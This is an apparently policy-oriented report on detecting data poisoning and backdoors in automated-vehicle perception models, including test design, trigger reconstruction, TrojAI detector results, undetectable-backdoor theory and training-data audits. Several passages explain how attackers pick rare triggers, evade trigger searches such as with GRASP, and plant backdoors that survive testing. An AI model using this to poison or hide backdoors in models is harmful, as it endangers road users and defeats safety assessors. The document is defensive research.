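A thousand scenes would be a lot for a test track, but a company with a large fleet could replay ten million recorded scenes. Replay is therefore worthwhile for finding triggers that occasionally occur naturally, such as the patches of mud that Zhang and colleagues imitated. An attacker can evade replay tests by choosing a trigger that hardly ever occurs naturally, as Han and colleagues did with their arrangement of traffic cones. Similarly, a simulator will never generate a sign with a yellow square if its library contains none.

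Even if the trigger appears during testing, the testers may not recognise it. A recogniser that is 99.9% accurate makes about 100 ordinary errors in 100,000 scenes, and the planted error would be one more. To find it, somebody would have to examine the errors individually and ask why the recogniser had read a clearly legible "30" as "80". If the sticker were on an "80" sign, the recogniser would read the sign correctly and there would be no error to examine.

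### Secret and randomised scenarios

Secret or random scenarios make it harder for a manufacturer to tune a vehicle to the tests, as some carmakers did when they programmed engines to detect emissions tests. Secrecy also stops an insider from checking a planned trigger against the list of tests. But an attacker doesn't need the list if the trigger is so unusual that the tests are unlikely to include it.

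Randomising tests helps only if the tests vary the feature that triggers the poisoned behaviour. Speed, distance and lane curvature are sensible parameters for testing a car's driving, but to find a trigger such as a yellow sticker on a sign, testers would also have to vary the appearance of the scene. Ten colours, five shapes, ten sizes and twenty positions make 10,000 different stickers. Testing all of them digitally on photographs of 50 kinds of sign takes 500,000 images, which is manageable for a computer. On a track, at five minutes per test, testing them on just one kind of sign would take about 35 days without a break.

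The number of possible triggers grows quickly as they become more complicated. There are about 50 million possible pairs of those stickers for each sign. A catalogue of stickers would also miss triggers that depend on how nearby vehicles move, or on a combination of graffiti and text.

A backdoor may respond to things that merely resemble its trigger, as it did in the experiment by Shuai and colleagues. Testers could therefore find some backdoors without an exact match by running a coarse search with a few hundred objects. The attacker could try to prevent this by adding near matches with correct labels to the training data, but would then have to tamper with more images.

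Surprise tests may be hard to reconcile with the UN rules. In April 2026 the standards body SAE International proposed that an assessor who finds a missing scenario should tell the manufacturer and request further evidence "under agreed upon protocols", according to GlobalAutoRegs. This is fair to the manufacturer and makes results easier to compare, but it gives advance notice of the test. GlobalAutoRegs also reports an SAE proposal to define confirmatory testing as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's own tests. Such a check would do very little to detect poisoning, because repeating a test that lacks the trigger should produce the same good result.

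Tests could be both unpredictable and repeatable. The manufacturer would first deposit a checksum of the finished weights, which would reveal any later change. The authority would then draw the scenarios at random and record them in the test report. The European Union already requires a record detailed enough for others to repeat the test, so the main change would be to choose the scenarios only after the checksum is deposited.

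### Test data held by the authority

Engineers cannot write a complete specification for perception. Hoss and colleagues note that the training set is the closest thing to one, and conclude that perception testing is in general incomplete. Poisoning makes this worse because the attacker changes the training set itself. If the supplier takes its test photographs from the same collection, those photographs may have the same false labels.

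An authority could avoid this by collecting photographs and having its own staff label them. A model trained on swapped "50" and "80" labels would do badly on such a set. The set would also reveal a model poisoned to misread all signs in snow, provided the authority reported results separately for each kind of weather. If 400 of 20,000 photographs show snow and the model misreads 90% of them, its overall accuracy falls by only 1.8 percentage points, which might pass for ordinary variation, but its accuracy in snow is 10%.

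Independent data could reveal an attack on one particular sign only if the collection included that sign, and a backdoor only if some photographs contained the trigger. Its advantage over the supplier's test set is that any photograph with a trigger would at least have the correct label.

The approach also has practical problems. A recogniser designed for one camera may perform poorly on pictures from another, even if nothing is wrong with its training, and lidar sensors can differ even more. The authority might have to record with the manufacturer's sensors and use a second, more accurate system to establish what was there. A 2021 review by Hoss and colleagues found that choosing scenarios and obtaining such reference data were both unsolved problems in perception testing. The review concentrated on detecting other road users, and reference data should be easier to obtain for signs, since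 a road authority knows which signs it has put up.

The authority would also have to keep the test photographs secret and replace some of them regularly. A supplier that obtained the photographs could train on them, and one that received detailed scores after every attempt could gradually tune its model to the test.

### Added objects and sudden changes of output

Testers can add objects to a scene and see whether the output changes, rather than wait for a trigger to appear. For example, a small sticker beside the numerals on a speed-limit sign should not make the system read "30" as "80". Testers don't need a labelled dataset, because they can compare the outputs for the same scene with and without the object.

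The existing track tests put objects in the vehicle's way but not on road signs. Extending them to a few dozen stickers, panels and arrangements of cones would be cheap and could catch crude triggers. Digital editing allows many more variations, but an edited image may not activate a backdoor that has a physical trigger. An object's material also affects whether it works as a trigger, so a tester would need several attempts before ruling out a suspicious object.

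A changed output does not prove that somebody poisoned the model. The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) shows an evasion attack, rather than poisoning, in which a sticker made a recogniser classify a stop sign as the end of a speed limit. From the output alone, a tester may be unable to tell an ordinary weakness from a backdoor. The authority can refuse approval in either case, but the follow-up differs. More training may remove an ordinary weakness, whereas suspected poisoning calls for an investigation of the data and the people who handled it.

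A tester can search more systematically by changing the input in small steps and looking for abrupt jumps in the output. Gradually covering the "3" on a "30" sign should make the recogniser less certain, but something is wrong if a square that covers no part of the numerals suddenly makes it certain of "80". The tester has more reason to suspect poisoning if the same square turns many different signs into "80", because ordinary weaknesses tend to depend more on the particular image.

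The European Commission already expects manufacturers to search a simulator's inputs widely enough to find combinations that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. An authority could ask for the same kind of search on the perception model, but it should not treat a clean result as proof that the model has no backdoor, because a dishonest trainer can in theory plant one that no practical test of the outputs would find.

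### Tests of the whole vehicle

A wrong reading matters only if the car acts on it, and only a test that includes the driving functions can show whether it does. Han and colleagues poisoned a lane detector, which then steered a small vehicle into trees. In another vehicle, a speed limiter or a second sensor might have prevented the crash.

But these safeguards can hide the fault. Suppose the recogniser reads a stickered sign as "80" while the car's map gives the limit as 30, and the car chooses the lower figure. The car passes the test, but it might obey the false reading on a new road that is missing from the map. Hoss and colleagues cite an NHTSA framework according to which object detection is much easier to assess by testing the perception outputs than by testing only the car's path. Assessors would learn more from the same track tests if they recorded both the outputs and the path. In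 2022 the Joint Research Centre described vehicle testing as a black-box approach that aims to ensure minimum levels of safety, so routine access to these outputs would be a change.

The most promising whole-vehicle test doesn't require the trigger. Under the European Commission's rules, assessors must check how the driving system reacts to a fault in any individual unit by feeding in signals that imitate the fault. They could use this method to send the planner a false "80" on a road with a limit of 30 and see what the car does. The rules refer to internal failures, but a poisoned recogniser sends a valid signal, so assessors would have to decide to test plausible but wrong readings as well as missing ones.

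A car that wrongly accelerates from 30 to 80 km/h needs about 41 metres to stop instead of 6, at the braking rate of 6 m/s² that the Commission assumes for most automated vehicles in an emergency. On urban and rural roads, the Commission requires an automated vehicle to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who is crossing in front of it only at speeds of up to 60 km/h, so the requirement no longer applies at 80 km/h.

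If the car stays at 30 because it compares the camera with the map, the authority knows that this safeguard works whatever the trigger looks like. But the test imitates only one fault at a time. An attacker who poisoned data shared by several sensors could make them all wrong at once, as in the experiment where a combined camera and lidar model followed the false lidar boxes.

The table compares the remedies by the kind of poisoning they would probably find.

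| Test | General loss of accuracy | One group of inputs, such as snow | Crude trigger, such as a plain sticker | Rare, chosen trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret or random scenarios | Yes | If the scenarios include the group | Only if testers vary appearance | Very unlikely |
| Authority-held data | Yes | Yes, with separate results for each group | Only if photographs contain it | Very unlikely |
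| Added objects | Not its purpose | No | Likely | Only with a near match |
| Search for sudden changes | Not its purpose | Unlikely | Likely | Sometimes |
| Whole vehicle | If errors are frequent | If tested in those conditions | If testers add it | Very unlikely, but false signals can show the consequences |

### Why testing is still worth doing

Accidental faults in training data are almost certainly more common than attacks, and testing is good at finding them. Suppose a labelling contractor misunderstood one country's signs, so the recogniser misreads 5% of them. Sixty independent tests on those signs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. An authority that dropped such tests because they miss backdoors would let through many simpler faults.

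Testing also limits what an attacker can do. The poisoned model must stay accurate on ordinary scenes to pass, which practically rules out availability poisoning. The trigger cannot be a common object, or it would activate during testing or normal driving. If the testers also try a range of stickers and cones, the attacker needs a more unusual or more exact trigger.

An exact trigger is harder to use on a real road. The attacker has to reproduce its shape, and for lidar its material, well enough that it works when sensed from a moving car at different distances and in different weather. An attacker with a good workshop and access to the same type of car could overcome this with practice, but would need more time and money and run a greater risk of being noticed.

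## Inspecting the finished model

An assessor with the recogniser's weights can calculate how any small change in a photograph would affect the output, follow a signal through the layers, and compare the network with others. Researchers have developed three main ways of using this access to look for backdoors.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, is the classic example of working backwards to a trigger. It looks for the smallest change that consistently produces a chosen misclassification, as the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes it. Suppose the recogniser distinguishes 50 kinds of sign. The assessor takes a few hundred clean photographs, chooses one output, such as "80", and searches for a patch that turns all of them into "80". The patch has a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from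 0 to 1. The altered photograph is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

and the search adjusts m and p to make

Σ L(f_θ(x′_i), "80") + λ · |m|

as small as possible. The first term falls as more photographs turn into "80". The second is the size of the mask multiplied by a constant λ, and it penalises large patches. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.

The assessor repeats the search for all 50 outputs. Making a clean network read every sign as "80" should take a large patch, because the patch has to override the numerals. In the poisoned network a small yellow square is enough, so "80" stands out for its unusually small patch. The assessor can then print the patch and try it on a real sign, which gives much better evidence than a suspicion score.

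If the backdoor works on only one kind of sign, the assessor has to run a search for every pair of true and false outputs, which means 2,450 searches instead of 50. Object detectors are harder to scan, because the trigger can also affect boxes anywhere in the picture. Older methods needed about 50 hours to scan one detector, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). ODSCAN, a method designed for object detectors, takes a few hundred seconds because it drops unpromising combinations early.

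The search works best for small, compact triggers. It can miss a trigger that tints the whole image, because no small patch reproduces the effect. Attackers can also train a network to evade the search. One such attack, GRASP, alters how sharply the network's output changes near the trigger, and it defeated searches of this kind while the backdoor kept working.

### Looking for unusual activations

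An activation is the number that one unit inside the network produces for a given photograph. The assessor can raise the activation of one unit at a time and watch the output. If raising a unit's activation makes the network read many different signs as "80", the network may be using that unit to detect the yellow square. The assessor then searches for a picture that strongly activates the unit, and this picture is a candidate for the trigger. Large networks have so many units that the method can take a lot of computing.

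Other methods examine which units respond together. One research team found that poisoned image classifiers contained shortcuts between early and late layers that clean ones lacked. A yellow square could plausibly produce such a shortcut, because recognising it takes much less processing than recognising a numeral. But clean networks can also have shortcuts, for example if every "80" sign in the training photographs hung from the same kind of gantry.

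### Training a classifier on other models

The third approach treats the weights as data. The assessor trains, say, 200 clean recognisers and 200 poisoned ones, and summarises each by statistics such as the average and spread of the weights in every layer. The assessor then trains a second, much simpler model to tell the two groups apart. This model can then check another recogniser very quickly.

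One such check examines the last layer of the classifier, which typically has a row of weights for each output. If a trigger makes the classifier read any sign as "80", the "80" row has to respond to a much wider range of internal signals than the other rows, so it tends to accumulate large positive weights. The assessor adds up the weights in each row and tests whether one sum is an outlier.

Comparing whole networks is harder because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can compute the same function with their weights in different places. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them helps with networks trained from scratch. On networks that recognise German traffic signs, sorting raised a detector's score from 0.44 to 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

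If the supplier adapted a public pretrained model, the assessor can subtract the original weights and examine only the difference, which makes detection much easier. But if the backdoor was already in the public model, the subtraction would probably remove most traces of it. The method also gives only a probability that the model contains a backdoor, and doesn't identify a trigger that could be tested on a sign.

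### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of these methods is TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started in 2019. NIST and other evaluators created 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. Research teams used some of the models to develop detectors, which they submitted as software packages. NIST then ran the detectors on other models withheld from the teams, using machines with no network connection.

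The first rounds used synthetic traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, with a coloured polygon as the trigger. The evaluators later added triggers that worked only in one colour or position, and colour filters that changed the whole picture. The object-detection rounds covered the same effects as the published attacks, from missed objects to false detections. Other rounds covered language models, cybersecurity tools and simulated agents.

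The main score, the area under the curve, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Reese and colleagues report results for trigger reconstruction and one form of weight analysis in three of the image rounds.

| Round | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
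| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.52 |

The first object-detection round used two network designs and one dataset. The second used more designs and several datasets, and weight analysis fell to little better than guessing, with none of the team's seven versions scoring above 0.56. The method had apparently learned to detect backdoors only in a particular kind of network. An authority that receives recognisers from many suppliers would face variety closer to that of the second round.

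The evaluators also ran detectors from each of three early image rounds on models from the other two. Several detectors that did well in their own round did badly in the others, although some later detectors transferred better. NIST therefore warns on the programme's website that a score applies only to the dataset tested and does not indicate a detector's general quality.

Weaker backdoors were also harder to detect, at least in language models. Four detectors had perfect scores on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. In a round on question answering, though, most detectors' scores fell very little. An attacker targeting a sign recogniser might accept a sticker that works on one car in three, so an authority should want detectors tested on weak backdoors as well.

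False alarms were a problem throughout. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In the first object-detection round, this happened with 8 of 72. One reason is that networks learn misleading shortcuts by themselves, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans, and an attacker could exploit some of them without altering the training data.

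In some rounds, the clean models wrongly flagged as poisoned had also received more adversarial training, in which developers include altered pictures to make a network more robust. If the same is true for vehicles, careful suppliers could be more likely to be falsely accused.

The programme's final report recommends that a dedicated team or a certification body test AI models before critical use, alongside checks on data sources and monitoring in operation. It found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than using those from one team alone. Large networks that perform simple tasks offered the most room to hide a backdoor, and a sign recogniser built on a big general-purpose vision model could well be one of these. Removing a backdoor without damaging the network remained unsolved, and nobody could be certain that a repaired model was free of backdoors.

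### Object detectors and driving models in 2026

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DistScan, a method that needs neither the model's weights nor a guess at the trigger. An object detector first proposes many candidate objects, then discards duplicates and weak candidates. If 10% of the labelled objects in the training data were pedestrians, roughly 10% of a clean detector's candidates should be pedestrians. Poisoning tends to disturb these proportions even in pictures without the trigger. DistScan counts the candidates in a set of clean pictures, measures how far their proportions differ from those in the training data, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a set threshold.

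DistScan correctly classified 97% of 288 models as clean or poisoned. It found between 83% and 100% of the poisoned models, depending on the attack, dataset and type of detector. In eleven of the twelve combinations it raised no false alarms, and in the other it wrongly flagged one of 18 clean models (5.6%). An older method wrongly flagged up to 67% of the clean models. ODSCAN, which had done well in TrojAI, found none of the poisoned models. It looks for a patch that changes one class of object into another, whereas these triggers affected every object in the scene.

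The false-alarm figures are less reassuring than they look because each combination was tested on only 18 clean models. A result of zero is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 15%, by the same calculation as for a run of road tests without a failure. Wang and colleagues also chose the threshold for the main results to maximise accuracy on the models they were testing. On 360 further models, including other attacks and detector designs, the average area under the curve was 0.87.

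An authority would also have to get the class proportions from the supplier. If the supplier counted its labels after the tampering, the reference would include the false labels, which might make the difference harder to see.

There is much less evidence for driving models. TrojAI had no round on lane detection, lidar or path planning, and DistScan, which counts classes, would not work directly on a lane detector. TrojAI's nearest equivalent was a set of simulated agents that had to cross a small grid without stepping into lava. One detector scored 0.99 on these agents and, without adjustment, 0.98 on a changed version of the grid. This is encouraging, but a grid of coloured squares is very different from a camera image of a road.

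### What an alarm is worth

About half the models in these tests were poisoned. Among recognisers that suppliers submit for approval, the share is presumably far smaller, and this changes what an alarm means. If r is the share of models that are poisoned, s the detector's sensitivity (the share of poisoned models it finds) and a its false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is right is

s · r / (s · r + a · (1 − r))

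Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, and the detector flags 90% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 poisoned models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or 1.8%, would actually be poisoned.

| Share of models poisoned | Alarms that are right | Passed models that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
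| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% |

An authority could hardly refuse approval because of an alarm that is wrong 98% of the time. It could investigate further, for example by reconstructing a trigger and testing it on the track. The same detector would be far more useful after a tip-off about a particular labelling company, when the chance of poisoning might be 1 in 10.

If a second detector with the same error rates also gave an alarm, and the two detectors made their mistakes independently, the 1.8% would rise to about 24%. TrojAI's results suggest that the mistakes would not be independent, since some clean models were misclassified by at least half the teams. The second alarm would then raise the figure by less.

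A pass lowers the chance that the model is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. This assumes that the detector's 90% sensitivity holds for the attack in question. An attacker who can test the model against the same detector would try to design an attack that it misses.

### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

Better detectors may not solve the problem if the attacker is the company that trains the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays a company to train a classifier with two possible outputs. The dishonest company replaces the agreed training procedure with its own, which produces a network and a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any input so that the network gives the opposite output.

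The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do more than negligibly better than guessing at telling a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the weaker version of the definition, the person checking can only submit inputs and observe outputs, while in the stronger version they can also see the parameters.

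If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind that is undetectable to someone who can only query the model. A one-way function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but practically all modern cryptography depends on them.

The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. In the running example, most of the photograph would serve as the message and the faintest brightness values of some pixels as its signature. A verification routine inside the network runs alongside the normal recogniser and overrides its output if the signature is valid. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored network differs from the original. Seeing other signed photographs would not help, because each signature is valid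 for only one message.

This backdoor would be awkward to use on a road. Faint pixel values would probably be lost when a camera captures a printed sign, although Goldwasser and colleagues describe a variant that tolerates some disturbance. An attacker with digital access to the camera's images would not have this difficulty.

Someone who can inspect the network might notice the verification routine, because the general construction makes no attempt to hide it. For this stronger inspector, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a narrower result about a method called random Fourier features. It uses a network with one hidden layer, whose weights g_j and offsets b_j are random numbers that stay fixed. Training sets only the output weights w_j:

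h(x) = sign( Σ w_j · cos(2π(g_j · x + b_j)) )

The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. These numbers look ordinary but share a hidden direction, which serves as the key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of the cosines and therefore the output. An inspector who has all the weights and the training data still cannot efficiently detect this, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. A similar result holds for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of unit, provided that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. This kind of backdoor is easier to copy, since anyone can work out the key by comparing one photograph before and after the change.

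*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 result for full access covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. Real sign recognisers have many layers, and training adjusts most or all of them. Later researchers extended the result to other networks with a cryptographic tool for scrambling programs, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes these constructions as far from practical. The theory therefore rules out any general guarantee based on querying the model. The practical position is less settled for deep networks whose weights are available.

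### Attackers who only supply data

These proofs apply only to an attacker who can add a routine to the network or choose its random numbers. A dishonest training team could do both, but a labelling contractor can do neither and has to rely on the supplier's ordinary training to learn the trigger from examples. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think that a backdoor planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable.

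*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more formal reason to think that poisoners are weaker. Suppose the contractor can influence the model only through false labels. If the supplier's training can learn from those labels which photographs contain the trigger, an assessor can learn it too by running the same training on a similar set of labelled examples. If the rule is too hard for the assessor to learn this way, it is also too hard for the supplier's training, so the backdoor will not work. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

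An authority cannot use this as a ready-made test, because the assessor needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including photographs with the trigger. The assessor would rarely have those before an incident. Kaneko's proof is also about reconstructing the rule behind a backdoor, not detecting that one exists. It does not cover poisoned images that the attacker has optimised around the trigger, as in some clean-label attacks.

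### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it. It compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. Because u is random, whoever planted the wrong answers cannot choose which sums the program receives. Repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

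The 2024 paper proves that similar methods, using only the model's outputs, work for some machine-learning tasks. But the correct answers must have a simple mathematical structure, such as one that closely follows a linear or polynomial formula. The methods do not yet help with sign recognition because there is no obvious way to split a photograph of a "30" sign into random photographs and then combine the answers.

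A cruder remedy is to add random noise to the photograph several times and average the outputs. This can disable a trigger that changes the picture less than the noise does, but a yellow sticker is a large change, and enough noise to hide it would probably make the numerals unreadable too. Further training is not certain to work either, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can rewrite any network so that the standard training algorithm leaves its weights unchanged.

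### Getting access to the weights

Most of these methods require the model's weights, which the vehicle manufacturer may not have in a usable form. The supplier may have delivered only a version compressed for the car's chip. Compression can hide the traces of a backdoor or produce patterns that resemble one, so the assessor would also want the original weights and proof that the version in the car was made from them.

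Weights arguably count as software that European authorities can ask to see, but a supplier might dispute this. It would have good reasons to resist disclosure, since anyone who copied the weights would have the recogniser without paying for the data or training, and could use them to design evasion attacks.

Inspection on the supplier's premises would reduce this risk. UN Regulation 155 already lets some confidential material stay with the manufacturer, and TrojAI offers a technical template for the inspection. The authority could bring its detector as a sealed software package, run it on a disconnected computer at the supplier and take away only the result. A checksum would have to show that the inspected weights match those in the approved vehicle, or a dishonest employee could present a clean model instead. The authority would also need to keep its detector secret, because an attacker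 with a copy could adjust the poisoning until the detector no longer flagged the model.

Methods that compare a recogniser with hundreds of others are harder to arrange, because the supplier is probably the only company with enough suitable photographs to train the comparison models. If those photographs are poisoned, the models that the assessor assumes are clean will have the same backdoor.

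## Auditing where the training data came from

An auditor of the training data can look for points where someone could have tampered with it, whereas an assessor who has only the finished sign recogniser must guess what an attacker might have planted. The audit depends on records that the supplier kept from the beginning, because nobody can work out later what a file contained before an unrecorded change.

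### Sources and collection records

The auditor would begin by listing every source of training data: the supplier's own test cars, the fleet, purchased collections, public datasets and computer-generated images. Adding up the images from each source can show whether any are unaccounted for. If the listed sources account for 150,000 of the 160,000 training images, then 10,000 have no known origin, which is far more than the attacks on lane detection needed.

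The auditor should next check the collection records, which should give each photograph's time, place, camera and operator. The auditor can compare a sample of them with records that other people control. For example, a photograph recorded as taken from a test car in Utrecht on 3 March needs a closer look if a garage's log shows that the car was in for repairs that day. The details stored with a picture are weak evidence alone, because an attacker can alter them too. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from six security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists such tampering as a risk.

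### Fingerprints and signed changes

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that can identify a file, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The hashes of a million images, at 32 bytes each, take up 32 megabytes, so an approval authority could keep the whole list without storing the images.

It could even keep just one hash. The supplier pairs up the hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until only one is left:

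parent = H(left, right)

This structure is called a Merkle tree. For a million photographs it has 20 levels, so the supplier can prove that a photograph belongs to the registered dataset by showing the photograph and 20 hashes. If the supplier replaces any photograph, the final hash changes.

The NSA recommends that a company digitally sign a dataset when it arrives and record every later change, signed by the person who made it, in an append-only log. Each entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. The company could still rebuild the entire log unless someone outside it holds a recent hash. Depositing one with the authority every month would take little effort.

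An employee with a valid signing key can still sign a poisoned change. The log doesn't prevent this, but it gives investigators a time and a key holder to start from.

Resized and cropped copies belong in the log too. In one attack by Han and colleagues, the tampering appeared only when the training software shrank the pictures. NSA advises companies to store permanent changes of this kind as new entries, which would let an auditor open the shrunken copies. If the software shrinks pictures only temporarily, during training, the auditor has to run the same step to see what the model received.

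### Web datasets that change after indexing

Some large public datasets consist of web addresses and captions, without the images. Everyone who uses such a dataset downloads the images themselves, possibly years after the curators compiled the list. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this delay by buying expired domains and putting different images at the listed addresses. According to the NSA's summary of the research, gaining enough control to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000. For one dataset, COYO-700M, it can cost as little as $60.

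Curators can keep replaced images out of a training set by publishing a hash of each image when they index it, provided that users discard any download that does not match. The check also rejects images that a website has harmlessly recompressed, so a developer short of data may be tempted to skip it. An auditor could ask how many files the check rejected. If the answer is none out of several million, the developer probably never ran it.

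Hashes do not detect tampering that happened before they were computed, because the altered data still matches its hash. For example, Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, and an attacker can edit pages shortly before one so that the false version enters the dataset before volunteers correct it. NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Pages scraped from the open web may have no earlier version to compare against. NSA suggests accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, because an attacker would then have to control many of them. Even if the sign recogniser's supplier never downloads web data, it could start from a pretrained vision model whose developers did.

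### Labels, pretrained weights and synthetic images

The auditor should read every version of the labelling instructions, because one sentence in them can change the labels on thousands of photographs. An instruction to label any sign that has a yellow mark as a temporary limit of 80 would plant the backdoor from the running example, even if every labeller acted in good faith.

The access records should show who labelled each photograph, whether that person could also edit the image, and whether labellers could choose their own photographs. Sending each photograph to two randomly chosen labellers limits what a few dishonest ones can do. If 2 labellers out of 100 conspire, they will both receive about one photograph in 4,950, or 32 in 160,000. This is a big reduction, but 32 is still more than the 20 images used in the smallest attack by Han and colleagues.

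Software now does much of the labelling. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes pipelines in which one model proposes labels and an automated check built on general-purpose vision models looks for mistakes. A labelling model with a backdoor can put false labels into the dataset even if everyone who handles the data is honest. An inventory of sources should therefore include the labelling models.

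NSA wants developers of pretrained weights to give assurances about the training data and certify that it contained no known compromised data. A developer can honestly certify this without having looked very hard. The auditor can also compare the hash of the downloaded weights with the one the developer published, which would expose a substituted file but not a backdoor from the original training. If the developer discloses nothing about its data, the auditor cannot trace the weights back any further than the download.

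Synthetic images can be easier to audit than photographs. If the supplier keeps the simulator version, the object library and the random seeds (the numbers that determine the simulator's random choices), the auditor can regenerate some of the images and compare them with the originals. The library needs the most attention, because an attacker who adds a yellow square to one "80" sign in it could affect every scene that uses the sign. Since the simulator supplies the labels automatically, perhaps nobody would look at the images.

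### The link to the installed model

Documentation of a dataset helps an auditor only if the car runs a model trained on that dataset. The supplier therefore needs a record that connects the hashes of the dataset, training code, settings and pretrained weights to the hash of the finished weights. A second record should connect those weights to the compressed version on the car's chip. The auditor can then trace the software in a test car back to its training data.

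These records still depend on the supplier's honesty, because an engineer could enter the hash of a clean dataset beside weights trained on a poisoned one. An auditor could repeat the training and compare the weights, but this takes as much computation as the original training, and small differences in how hardware performs calculations can produce different weights even from the same data.

### Proving that a model used the declared data

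Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a cheaper check. In their method, the developer gives the auditor the data, code and settings, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The developer must also calculate the random seed for the training from the hashes of all the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

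Here d₁ to dₙ are the training examples and r is a random number the developer chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example changes the whole order, which makes it very hard to afterwards invent a false dataset that fits the same weights.

The auditor then tests whether the model really learned from the declared examples. A model tends to do unusually well on examples it has just trained on, and Choi and colleagues measure this for an example d and weights W as

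M(d, W) = average loss on validation examples − loss on d

If the developer declares that an example was used between the ninth and tenth checkpoints, M should jump between those checkpoints. The auditor can run this test on 1% of the examples and then retrain only the suspicious stretches. The tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining.

The method exposed several kinds of false record in experiments with GPT-2, a small language model. Undeclared additions were harder to find, because an auditor cannot test examples without knowing what they are. When the researchers secretly added 5% of data from a different source to one stretch of training, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and retraining that stretch confirmed the discrepancy. A small addition in a few places would escape detection, and Choi and colleagues state that their method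 cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. They also expect the tests may need adjusting for image models, which are typically trained on the same pictures many times.

*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) specifically targets backdoors. An auditor repeats each training step straight after the developer, using the declared examples but updating only the model's last layers. If the resulting weights differ from the developer's by more than is normal between honest runs, the auditor rejects the step. The check is three times faster than the training step and could help a supplier catch an engineer who secretly swaps data. But Seddik and colleagues tested it on language models with at least 10% of the examples in a batch poisoned. If poison is spread thinly across a supplier's batches of 256 photographs, an affected batch may contain only one poisoned photograph, or 0.4%.

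*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer system that keeps a signed, append-only record of training. The system records a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at every step, and auditors replay some steps at random. If they replay 1% of the steps, they have a 92% chance of replaying at least one that departed from the declared procedure when there are 250 such steps, but only about a 10% chance when there are 10. Recording made training up to 1.19 times slower for a language model with two billion parameters. The fast version relies on the engineering assumption that the developer, who controls the computer, cannot alter its deliberately obscured software. A determined insider might be able to.

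The system also lets an auditor ask whether a particular example was in the training data, which would be very useful after an incident. If police found that a labelling company had tampered with 5,000 photographs, an authority could ask every supplier whether any of those photographs had gone into an approved model.

Cryptography can provide stronger evidence, but it requires far more computation. A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor confirm that a calculation followed the declared steps without seeing the private data in it. Anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a limited form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues,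 2026) cites about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that rate, a supplier would need more than 300 days to prove a run of 30,000 steps.

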